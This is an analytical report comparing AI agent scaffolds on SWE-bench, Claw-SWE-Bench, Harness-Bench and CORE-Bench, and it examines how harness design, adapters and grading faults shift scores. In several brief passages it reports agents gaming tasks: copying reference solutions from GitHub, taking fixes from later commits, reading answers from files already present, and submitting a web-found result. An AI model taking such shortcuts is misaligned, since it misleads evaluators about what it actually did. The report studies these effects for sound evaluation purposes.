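The largest gaps appear on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a reduced version of Verified that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses. Zhang and colleagues cite the leaderboard's comparison of SWE-agent with HAL Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold. When HAL Generalist replaced SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. These gaps show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a good model's score, but they are less useful for judging the choice between two scaffolds built for repairing code.

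### Epoch AI's upgrade in February 2026

In June 2025, Epoch AI's own runs used SWE-agent's tools, which some models could not call. Epoch AI replaced this set-up on 12 February 2026. The current scaffold is a simple loop that shows the model after each turn how many tokens it has left. It provides a bash tool and two tools for editing files, one in Anthropic's text-editor format and one in OpenAI's patch format. Epoch AI chose these formats because they have public specifications, have barely changed over several generations of models, and are common among other developers too. A model is therefore likely to have used at least one of them in training.

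Epoch AI says models reach the current token limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. A day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds.

Epoch AI re-evaluated its key models but gives no figure for the rise in their scores. Its main graph now omits results from before the upgrade, so readers can't mistake the jump for progress in the models. DeepSeek R1's 24.6-point deficit suggests the old tools could hide much of a model's ability, though the new test environments and token limits may also have contributed to the rise.

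### Claude Opus 4.5 on two benchmarks

Guo and colleagues, who took scores from leaderboards and developers' reports, found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a negligible difference of four tasks. Anthropic's own figure is 80.9%, which is 3.3 points above the OpenHands score. Guo and colleagues attribute developers' higher scores in such comparisons to scaffold decisions, including how to select among candidate answers and how much computation to use.

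That attribution is too strong, because the reasoning settings differ. The 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent came from a run with extended thinking, and the same model scored 74.4% in the same scaffold at medium reasoning effort. Those two scores differ by 2.4 points with no change of scaffold, compared with the 3.3 points between the OpenHands score and Anthropic's figure.

The gap is wider on SWE-Bench Pro. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard scaffold of SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboard, and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both numbers from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. The 9.5-point difference is nearly twice the 4.9 points that separated the top six models in the SEAL scaffold, so a change of scaffold can reorder the top of a leaderboard. This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because the top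 models on any leaderboard have similar scores and including weaker ones would widen the range.

Adding one tool, Morph's WarpGrep, a separate agent that searches the code for the main one, raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Internet access may explain part of the 9.5-point gap between SEAL and Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved on the original benchmark. The model still solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. The 114 lost tasks amount to 15.6 points on the 731 public tasks, so a difference in web access between two scaffolds could by itself produce a gap larger than 9.5 points.

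### Three models in three scaffolds

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. During a run, the agent can now connect only to the model's address. They used the new set for a better-controlled comparison of three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling), each at its highest thinking setting.

Each model ran in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another coding agent. Like OpenCode, Pi has separate tools for reading, searching and editing. Neither sets a limit on a command, whereas mini-SWE-agent kills any command after 30 seconds. Every run had a context window of 1 million tokens, 50 minutes per task, and no cap on turns or thinking. The table shows the resolve rates, with the number of tasks solved from a "Hard" subset of 51 in brackets:

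| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 6 tasks, 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 11 tasks, 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 48 tasks, 7.5 points |

GLM-5.3's scores do not differ significantly between any two scaffolds. Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 6 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode (*p* = 0.03). Dan and colleagues call this difference significant, but they made nine such comparisons, and a standard correction for nine would raise *p* to about 0.27. Mismatched versions of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, may also have contributed to the gap. Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different version from the grader's, which crashed the grader in five of Kimi's trials with Pi and two with OpenCode. If all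 seven patches were correct, the gap would be 8 tasks instead of 11.

Inkling's result is much more certain. It solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. It also scored clearly lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent. Pi can't be a poor scaffold in general, since GLM-5.3 got its best score there. Something about the combination of Inkling and Pi lowered the score, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

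Token use also depended on the combination of model and scaffold. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, so a user who chose Pi could halve token use and lose at most 1.6 points. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. For the same model and scaffold, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, which suggests that agents fail more often by going on too long than by giving up.

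How the model spent its time mattered in every scaffold. GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code, while Inkling spent 42–51% reading and searching. With the scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant, runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success for all three models. This correlation doesn't show that testing caused the success, because an agent may be more likely to test when it already has a working patch.

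### Whether the spread has narrowed

Guo and colleagues say that the spread is narrower for "Claude Opus 4/4.5" than for earlier models, and give scores of 73.2%, 76.8% and 77.6%. The first score is for Opus 4 and the other two are for Opus 4.5, so the comparison doesn't hold the model fixed. When the two models are treated separately, the scores from independent scaffolds are 5.6 points apart for Opus 4 and 0.8 points apart for Opus 4.5.

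Percentage points also become a poor measure near the top of the scale. When a model already solves 97% of the tasks, no better scaffold can add more than 3 points. An alternative is to compare odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. A scaffold that lifts a model from 50% to 60% raises its odds from 1 to 1.5. The same improvement by a factor of 1.5 would lift another model from 90% to only 93.1%. The following table applies this measure to some of the pairs above:

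| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2%, SWE-agent | 38.8%, Agentless | 15.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8%, mini-SWE-agent | 63.7%, Anthropic's | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9%, mini-SWE-agent | 72.7%, Anthropic's | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8%, mini-SWE-agent | 80.9%, Anthropic's | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Inkling, on Pro V2 | 84.1%, Pi | 91.6%, OpenCode | 7.5 | 2.1 |
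| Kimi K3, on Pro V2 | 96.0%, Pi | 97.7%, OpenCode | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3, on Pro V2 | 95.6%, mini-SWE-agent | 96.6%, Pi | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The three Claude models on Verified come closest to a consistent series, because each row compares mini-SWE-agent with the developer's own scaffold. The gap between the two scaffolds shrinks from 10.9 points to 4.1. The odds ratio shrinks too, so the 100% ceiling does not explain all of the narrowing. However, replacing Opus 4.5's extended-thinking score with its medium-effort score of 74.4% raises the odds ratio to about 1.5, slightly above the figure for Sonnet 4. The trend therefore depends on which reasoning setting is the fairer match.

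Inkling's 2026 ratio equals GPT-4o's 2024 ratio, though its gap in points is half as large. On the Hard tasks, where it has more room to improve, Inkling solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with Pi, a gap of 22 points. GLM-5.3's results on the Hard tasks varied by a single task. Kimi K3's high ratio is weak evidence because it depends on the 11 tasks that may be due partly to chance and partly to the Node fault.

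Other recent results show large differences where scores are further from the ceiling. In *HarnessX* (2026), automated edits to a scaffold raised GPT-5.4 from 45% to a peak of 64% on 55 Verified tasks, though this overstates the gain because the peak was chosen from several rounds on so few tasks. The same process produced no lasting improvement for Qwen3.5. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with at least three scaffolds each and found a median range of 13.6 points between a model's highest and lowest scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's command-line agent and 80.2% in the TongAgents scaffold.

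Leaderboards can exaggerate the differences between scaffolds because their entries don't share a budget. SWE-bench's full Verified leaderboard accepts any system, from simple loops to those that make many attempts and review them before submitting one. Leaderboards can also understate the differences, since teams have little reason to submit a scaffold that performs badly. The ten entries with Claude Sonnet 4 in *What's in a Benchmark?* have a typical score of 71% and a best score of 76.8%, but these figures cover only the scaffolds that teams chose to submit.

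## Claw-SWE-Bench: when the scaffold is badly connected to the test

SWE-bench's grader expects a patch in a specific form. SWE-agent and similar scaffolds produce one at the end of each run, but general-purpose agents usually don't. OpenClaw, an open-source agent for everyday tasks such as office work and browsing, finishes with a reply to its user. To test it on SWE-bench, an evaluator has to write an adapter, the code that gives the agent its task and passes its work to the grader. If the adapter loses some of that work, the score falls even though the agent is no worse.

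*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets common rules for such adapters. The benchmark has 350 issues from 43 repositories in eight programming languages, with 300 taken from SWE-bench Multilingual and 50 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified Mini. Every scaffold gets essentially the same task prompt, the same starting repository and an hour per task, and one program collects all the patches. Each scaffold keeps its own system prompt, tools and stopping rules, since these are what the benchmark compares.

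### From 19.1% to 73.4%

OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 solved 67 of the 350 tasks (19.1%) through a minimal adapter and 257 (73.4%) through the full one.

The minimal adapter asks the model to type out the patch in its final reply. The patch must quote a few unchanged lines around each edit, under a header that gives the number of lines before and after the edit. If the Django login fix adds two lines to a six-line passage, the header must give counts of six and eight, and the quoted lines must match the file. A wrong count or a missing line break at the end can make the whole patch unusable. The grader could not apply the patch on 69.1% of the tasks, so it never tested those fixes.

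The full adapter resets the repository, deletes any later commits, and creates a fresh OpenClaw agent for each task with its memory, web and sub-agent tools switched off. The prompt takes the agent through eight phases, including reproducing the bug and running the tests. The model is not asked for a patch. It edits the files directly, and a program then uses Git to compare them with the originals and write the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

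Collecting the patch this way also means that a correct edit counts even if the agent crashes or runs out of time before its final reply. The adapter removes files unrelated to the fix, such as the notes and session logs that NanoBot, another agent in the study, writes into the repository. These would otherwise end up in the patch.

The published totals show that at least 43 of the 54 points gained came from tasks where the minimal adapter's patch failed to apply and so was never tested. Its patches failed to apply on 242 tasks and applied on 108, of which it solved 67. The full adapter solved 190 more tasks in total. At most 41 of those could come from the 108 tasks where the minimal adapter's patches applied, so at least 149 came from the other 242.

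Some of those lost patches were probably wrong. Of the patches that did apply, 62% passed. If the lost ones had passed at the same rate, OpenClaw would have scored 62%, and the new prompt and other changes would account for the remaining 11 points or so. They may account for more, because short, easy fixes are also the easiest to type out correctly, so the lost patches may have had a lower success rate. Zheng and colleagues warn that they did not design the comparison to separate the effects of the adapter's parts.

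Most of the 54-point difference, then, reflects work that never reached the tests. The prompt is the change that most clearly counts as agent design, and it can explain only part of the rest. Someone using OpenClaw on their own code would not have the patch problem, because they would keep the edited files. It is therefore misleading to quote the 54 points as the effect of a better agent.

A bad connection can also raise a score. Some of the Multilingual test environments still contained later commits with the real fix. Deleting them lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 Multilingual tasks from 84.7% to 76.7% and Kimi K2.6's by 5 points, but GPT-5.5's by about one point or less. The minimal adapter left the commits in place, so their deletion can't explain its low score.

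### Five scaffolds under the same rules

The fairer comparison is between five scaffolds that all use full adapters. The table gives the resolve rate, the number of tasks solved and the total cost of the 350 tasks:

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Cost | Qwen 3.6-flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% (257) | $277 | 66.0% (231) | $71 |
| Hermes | 71.1% (249) | $331 | 62.6% (219) | $103 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% (246) | $383 | 58.3% (204) | $49 |
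| GenericAgent | 63.1% (221) | $86 | 38.6% (135) | $15 |
| NanoBot | 60.9% (213) | $769 | 47.4% (166) | $133 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, a cheaper and weaker model. When nine models all run in OpenClaw, their scores range from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini to 78.0% for GPT-5.5, a gap of 29.4 points.

The ranges of 27.4 and 29.4 points aren't directly comparable, because one covers five scaffolds and the other nine models. Adding an entry can widen a range but never narrow it. For scores drawn from a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.33 standard deviations with five entries and 2.97 with nine. Standard deviations don't grow with the number of entries in this way. They are 11.4 points for the scaffolds with Qwen, 9.1 for the models, and 5.4 for the scaffolds with GLM. By this measure, the choice of scaffold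 mattered more than the choice of model when the scaffolds ran Qwen, and less when they ran GLM.

A range also depends heavily on its lowest score. Without Seed 2.0-mini, the models' scores span 16.6 points, and without GenericAgent, the scaffolds' scores with Qwen span 18.6 points.

Chance also contributes to the differences in score, because Zheng and colleagues ran each combination only once. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores of five identical scaffolds would span about 3.5 points on average. The three best scaffolds with GLM are only 3.1 points apart, so their order means little, but chance can't explain the 27.4-point spread.

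Single scores can be unstable. A revised version of the paper lists OpenClaw at 72.0% with GLM and 60.9% with Qwen, 1.4 and 5.1 points lower than in the first version. Some model providers differed between the versions, so this is not a pure rerun. But the new Qwen figure is below the 62.6% that Hermes scored with Qwen in the first version, so OpenClaw's lead with that model is not secure.

The scaffolds also had different turn limits. NanoBot stops after 30 turns, ZeroClaw after 50 and Hermes after 300, while OpenClaw averaged 81 turns per task with GLM. Scaffolds count turns differently, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but the low cap may have cut off some of NanoBot's runs. Only Hermes had an explicit setting for high reasoning effort. Part of the spread in scores may therefore come from settings that a user could easily change.

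Spending more did not reliably raise the score. With GLM, NanoBot cost $3.61 per solved task, compared with $1.08 for OpenClaw and $0.39 for GenericAgent. Costs varied even more between models. In OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 70.3% of the tasks for $8 in total, while GPT-5.5 solved 78.0% for $1,399.

### Harness-Bench and the opposite ranking

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on a wider range of work. Only 22 of its 106 tasks are software engineering. In one office task, the agent must read a sales table and a policy document, leave out returned goods, and produce a data file and a Word memo with matching totals. Six scaffolds each attempted every task once with each of eight models, for 5,088 runs. Codex added 106 more, bringing the total to 5,194.

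The score for a run is not a resolve rate. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{security} \times \text{completion} \times \text{process}$$

Security is 0 if the agent breaks an explicit rule on permissions or secrets, and 1 otherwise. Completion measures the finished work. Process is the average of three marks, for handling errors, using tools suitably and acting consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives these marks after reading the record of the run.

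NanoBot averaged 76.2 out of 100 and OpenClaw 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Completion alone differs by 21.6 points, so the gap does not come from the scoring formula. It is also unlikely to be due to chance, because each average covers 848 runs.

In Claw-SWE-Bench, OpenClaw came first with both models and NanoBot came last or second to last. The different kinds of task may be enough to explain the reversal, but the set-ups differ too. Yao and colleagues started from each scaffold's default configuration and enabled only the tools and permissions the tasks required, whereas the Claw-SWE-Bench adapters restricted and isolated OpenClaw specifically for bug fixing. Neither study identifies the cause, so it isn't safe to apply either ranking to other work.

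In these studies, stronger models depend less on the scaffold. Models with higher average scores in Harness-Bench generally varied less across the six scaffolds, just as GLM varied less than Qwen in Claw-SWE-Bench.

Yao and colleagues also looked for recurring symptoms in failed runs, and one run could show several:

| Symptom | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Output in the wrong format, such as malformed JSON | 36.4% |
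| Tool error without effective recovery | 24.6% |
| Missing evidence or unsupported claims | 14.6% |
| Required file never produced | 11.1% |
| Progress lost in a long or interrupted task | 9.3% |

Wrong formats were the most common symptom, but not all of them are connection faults. An agent that writes a broken data file when the user asked for a valid one has failed the task. In Claw-SWE-Bench, however, the minimal adapter required the hand-typed patch, and the software maintainers had never asked for it.

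### Checking for connection faults

Some failures would also affect ordinary users of the scaffold, while others come only from the test conditions, and it is useful to tell them apart. Liu and Han found both kinds. OpenCode's search tools download a program when the agent first uses them, which fails in a test without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance because the test conditions caused this failure. OpenCode also scored 8 to 9 points below two other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, and the lower score was associated with replies cut off at the output limit. OpenCode does not continue such replies, so this is a weakness of the scaffold and model together that would also affect a user with the same output limit.

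An evaluator can start by counting, for each scaffold, the patches that are empty or do not apply. This check alone would have revealed the problem with the minimal adapter. The scaffold's own report of how a run ended is not enough. For Hermes, ZeroClaw and NanoBot, the Claw-SWE-Bench adapters record a normal stop whenever the program exits without an error and has printed some text, so a run that explains the fix but changes no files gets the same label as a successful one.

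The evaluator can also test the hand-over without a model by placing the maintainers' fix in the repository and letting the adapter collect and submit it. A failure then points to a fault in the adapter or the grader. *When Agents Fail* (2026) lists this hand-over of the patch among the steps in SWE-bench that are sensitive to the scaffold.

If a model often makes malformed tool calls or calls missing tools in one scaffold but rarely does so in another, the tool format is a likely cause. The evaluator should then check whether the scaffold returned a clear error message and whether the model recovered.

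If many runs ended at a cap, such as NanoBot's 30 turns, that would suggest the scaffold was stopping them early. Very short runs also need checking. GenericAgent's runs with Qwen averaged 321 seconds, compared with 636 for OpenClaw's, and produced little more than a third as much text. Its low score could come from stopping too soon, a broken connection, or a loop that suits the model badly. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but the records of individual runs might.

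**Reading failed runs.** The most informative records are of tasks that one scaffold solved and the other failed, since the model has shown that it can solve them. A small random sample goes a long way. If a fault affects a tenth of the failed runs, the chance that at least one of 20 contains it is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The cleanest way to test for a suspected fault in the hand-over is to rebuild the patch from the saved files and grade it again. The agent's decisions stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the connection. Evaluators should apply these checks to every scaffold and also read some successful runs, because runs in which the agent copied the answer from a later commit won't be among the failures.

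## CORE-Bench: a score that nearly doubled under Claude Code

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using its code and data. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and their code is in Python or R. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives only the code, the data and a README file for each of 45 papers. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. For one question, the agent has to identify which group in a heart study had the highest median value of a certain measurement. It must find the right R script, install its packages, change file paths that don't work on the new machine, and compare the medians.

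The benchmark's makers ran each paper's code three times themselves. A numerical answer passes if it falls inside a 95% prediction interval around their results:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three results, and $t$ is 4.30. The interval allows for randomness in the code. But if the code gives the same result every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, so the grader rejects an answer even if only its last decimal place differs.

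### The results of December 2025

CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which researchers at Princeton run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes HAL as shared infrastructure for comparing models, scaffolds and benchmarks. The HAL team built a standard scaffold for CORE-Bench, called CORE-Agent, that could run any model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent.

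About a week later, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did much better in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and published them on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code, solving 35 tasks instead of 19. The tasks and the automatic grader were the same, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.01 even if the two runs had as few solved tasks in common as possible). The Claude Code run was also cheaper, at $87 on HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, compared with $153 and $169 for the model's two entries at 42%.

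Carlini had also found faults in the grading. The zero-width intervals were one, and some questions had more than one valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted its answers on eight affected tasks, and dropped a task that needed a dataset no longer online. Its score in Claude Code rose to 95%, or 42 of 44 tasks. (Adding eight to 35 gives 43, so the original count must already have included either the dropped task or one of the eight.)

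Changing the scaffold therefore accounts for 35.6 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and correcting the benchmark accounts for the other 17.7. The team published a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so benchmark errors may also have lowered the CORE-Agent score. Even if CORE-Agent had also gained all eight tasks from the corrections, it would have solved 27 of 44, and Claude Code would still lead by 34 points.

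Three other Claude models also ran in both scaffolds. All the scores below predate the corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% (15) | 47% (21) | +6 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% (23) | 42% (19) | −4 | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (20) | 62% (28) | +8 | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% (19) | 78% (35) | +16 | +35.6 |

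Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. But its loss of four tasks is weak evidence, because a difference that small can't be statistically significant, no matter which tasks both runs solved. The loss also depends on the reasoning setting, since no Opus 4.1 entry with high reasoning on HAL's leaderboard scored above 42%. Sonnet 4.5's gain would be significant only if CORE-Agent solved at most two tasks that Claude Code failed.

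### Two hypotheses

The HAL team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

If tuning is the cause, Claude models should do worse in other scaffolds generally, and models from other developers should not get the same boost from Claude Code. If the instructions are the cause, strong models from every developer should do poorly in CORE-Agent. The 2025 results can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only one developer's models in two scaffolds. The two 4.5 models gained the most, but they were the newest models as well as the most likely to have had such tuning.

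The HAL team had used one scaffold for all models because it assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled. After these results, the team considered choosing scaffolds to suit particular models. It also pointed out that a company that makes both has a commercial advantage, because it can train its model to work well in its own scaffold and an independent scaffold developer usually can't.

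### The corrected benchmark

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer from a file already in the repository without reproducing anything. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, leaving 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1. They also changed the grader to accept tiny numerical differences, unrounded results and, for some questions, more than one answer.

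They then ran three models in three scaffolds each. The table gives the score, the number of tasks solved and the reasoning setting:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (32), none | 82.1% (32), thinking | Claude Code 89.7% (35), thinking |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (39), none | 82.1% (32), none | Claude Code 92.3% (36), adaptive |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (20), medium | 84.6% (33), high | Codex 94.9% (37), medium |

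Claude Code's advantage for Opus 4.5 is now three tasks, which could easily be chance, and the reasoning settings differ. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.4. With reasoning set to medium in both scaffolds, it solved every task in Codex that it solved in CORE-Agent, plus 17 more.

Neither hypothesis fits these results in its simple form. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet it solved every task with CORE-Agent, so that scaffold's instructions did not stop it and it didn't need Claude Code. The results show some sign of a smaller advantage for a developer's own scaffold. With Codex also set to high, GPT-5.4 solved 38 tasks, and each model solved three to five more tasks in its developer's scaffold than in OpenCode. None of these differences is significant on its own, and OpenCode may be a weaker scaffold for this work.

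### Why the CORE-Agent score rose from 42% to 82.1%

Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent almost doubled between the two studies, although the model and the scaffold had the same names. Nadgir and colleagues don't explain the rise, but several things changed.

Only 14 of the 39 tasks come unedited from the original benchmark. In the most extreme case, if Opus 4.5 failed all 16 removed tasks in 2025 and solved all 10 new ones in 2026, only three of the 29 surviving tasks had to change from failed to solved. That case is unlikely, because many of the removed tasks offered a shortcut, and the agent had probably solved some of them. If it solved the removed tasks at its average rate of 42%, it solved about 12 of the surviving tasks in 2025, and it must have solved at least 22 of them in 2026.

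The edits and the looser grading could account for much of that increase. Regrading had already added seven or eight tasks to Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code, and some of CORE-Agent's correct answers may also have been marked wrong.

The running conditions may also have changed. In 2026, CORE-Agent had five hours, 200 steps and one retry per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and three retries. The HAL team's announcement does not give the limits for the 2025 runs. A new version of the scaffold could matter too. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in Codex version 0.122 than in version 0.130, where it wrote a quarter as many output tokens.

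A combination of these changes seems the most likely explanation. Both teams have released their logs, so someone could apply the new grader to the old answers and see how much of the rise remains. Until then, the 36-point gap of 2025 does not establish a lasting difference between CORE-Agent and Claude Code.

### What the agents did differently

GPT-5.4's run on the heart study shows one way CORE-Agent failed. The links in the working directory were out of date, and the model's search stopped one folder above the script it needed. After eight messages, it took the wrong group's name from an unrelated notebook. In Codex, the same model worked for 56 messages, redirected the file paths and ran the original script.

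In another task, CORE-Agent's data links pointed to the directory of a different run, so the data folder was empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed the bad links, replaced them and solved the task. The links look like a fault in the test set-up, similar to the lost patches in Claw-SWE-Bench. Part of the difference between the two models' scores in CORE-Agent may therefore reflect how well each repairs a broken set-up.

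GPT-5.4 also tended to stop early in CORE-Agent. It averaged 36 messages on tasks it failed and 37 on tasks it solved, so it did not work longer on harder problems. In Codex, it needed about 75 messages to solve the tasks it had failed in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues attribute the early end of the heart-study run to CORE-Agent's output format.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that CORE-Agent led models to read answers from pictures of graphs instead of from the code's text output. Opus 4.5 did this in 62% of runs with CORE-Agent and 3% with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 did it in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent and 1% with Codex. Reading graphs worked 93% of the time after the original code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time after the agent had abandoned that code. Graph reading alone can't explain GPT-5.4's low score, because Opus 4.5 did it more often and scored 82.1%.

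When code was broken, agents that found the cause and made a targeted repair succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both methods, which suggests that task difficulty explains little of it. Agents in Codex made targeted repairs 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents in CORE-Agent. But Codex ran only GPT models, so this difference may be partly due to the models rather than the scaffold.

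Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but six in each set were tasks it failed with the other scaffold. It solved every task with at least one of its three scaffolds. The causes of failure also differed. Across all the models in this comparison, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity, while nine of OpenCode's 20 failures and five of Claude Code's seven were timeouts. Claude Code might well have scored higher with the five hours that CORE-Agent had.

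### The model-scaffold interaction

Four of the scores are enough to calculate an interaction:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | CORE-Agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | +17.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | −33.3 |

The interaction is the difference between the two numbers in the last column:

$$(100 - 82.1) - (51.3 - 84.6) = 17.9 + 33.3 = 51.2 \text{ points}$$

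That amounts to 20 of the 39 tasks. CORE-Agent scores higher than OpenCode with Opus 4.6 and lower with GPT-5.4, and both differences are significant (*p* below 0.02 even with the least favourable overlap). CORE-Agent scores 7.7 points lower on average across the two models, but this average doesn't describe the difference for either one.

The order of the models also reverses. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 48.7 points with CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by a single task with OpenCode, which is effectively a tie.

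The comparison has two flaws. GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning effort in CORE-Agent and at high effort in OpenCode, while Opus 4.6 had no reasoning in either. Switching between medium and high changed the result by only one task in Codex, so it probably explains little of a 13-task gap, though it could matter more in another scaffold. CORE-Agent also had far more time per task, but even if extra time had let Opus 4.6 solve every task in OpenCode without helping GPT-5.4, the interaction would still be 33.3 points.

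### Models trained in one scaffold

The training data of commercial models is not public, so it is hard to test whether Anthropic or OpenAI has fitted a model to a scaffold. Open models are easier to test. The loss of up to 29 points mentioned earlier comes from *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), which compared fine-tuned models with the untuned models they started from. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified for two such pairs. Both tuned models had trained on records from OpenHands:

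| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, tuned | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, tuned | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The 29-point loss is the Nebius model's drop from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. Fine-tuning still raised its score in mini-SWE-agent by 6.4 points, compared with 24.5 in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code and 8.2 in OpenCode. Most of the benefit therefore carried over from OpenHands to Claude Code, but much less carried over to OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

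SWE-Lego, by contrast, gained more from fine-tuning in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6 points). In OpenCode it did worse than the untuned model, because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. A model trained in one scaffold can thus do well in a very different one, and its worst loss may come from a detail such as message format. Part of the gaps may also come from differences in testing, since Thangarajah and colleagues used previously reported OpenHands scores for the tuned models instead of running those tests themselves.

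Training on several formats did not solve the problem. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, which had such training, scored 50.8% in Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues also trained a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included a written plan. When they tested it without asking for a plan, it gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The gain also held in a newer version of Claude Code.

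*Orchard* (2026) uses the term "harness lock-in" for severe cases. OpenSWE-32B, which was trained in a single scaffold, solved no Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in the Kimi-CLI scaffold, while Orchard-SWE solved 20.1%.

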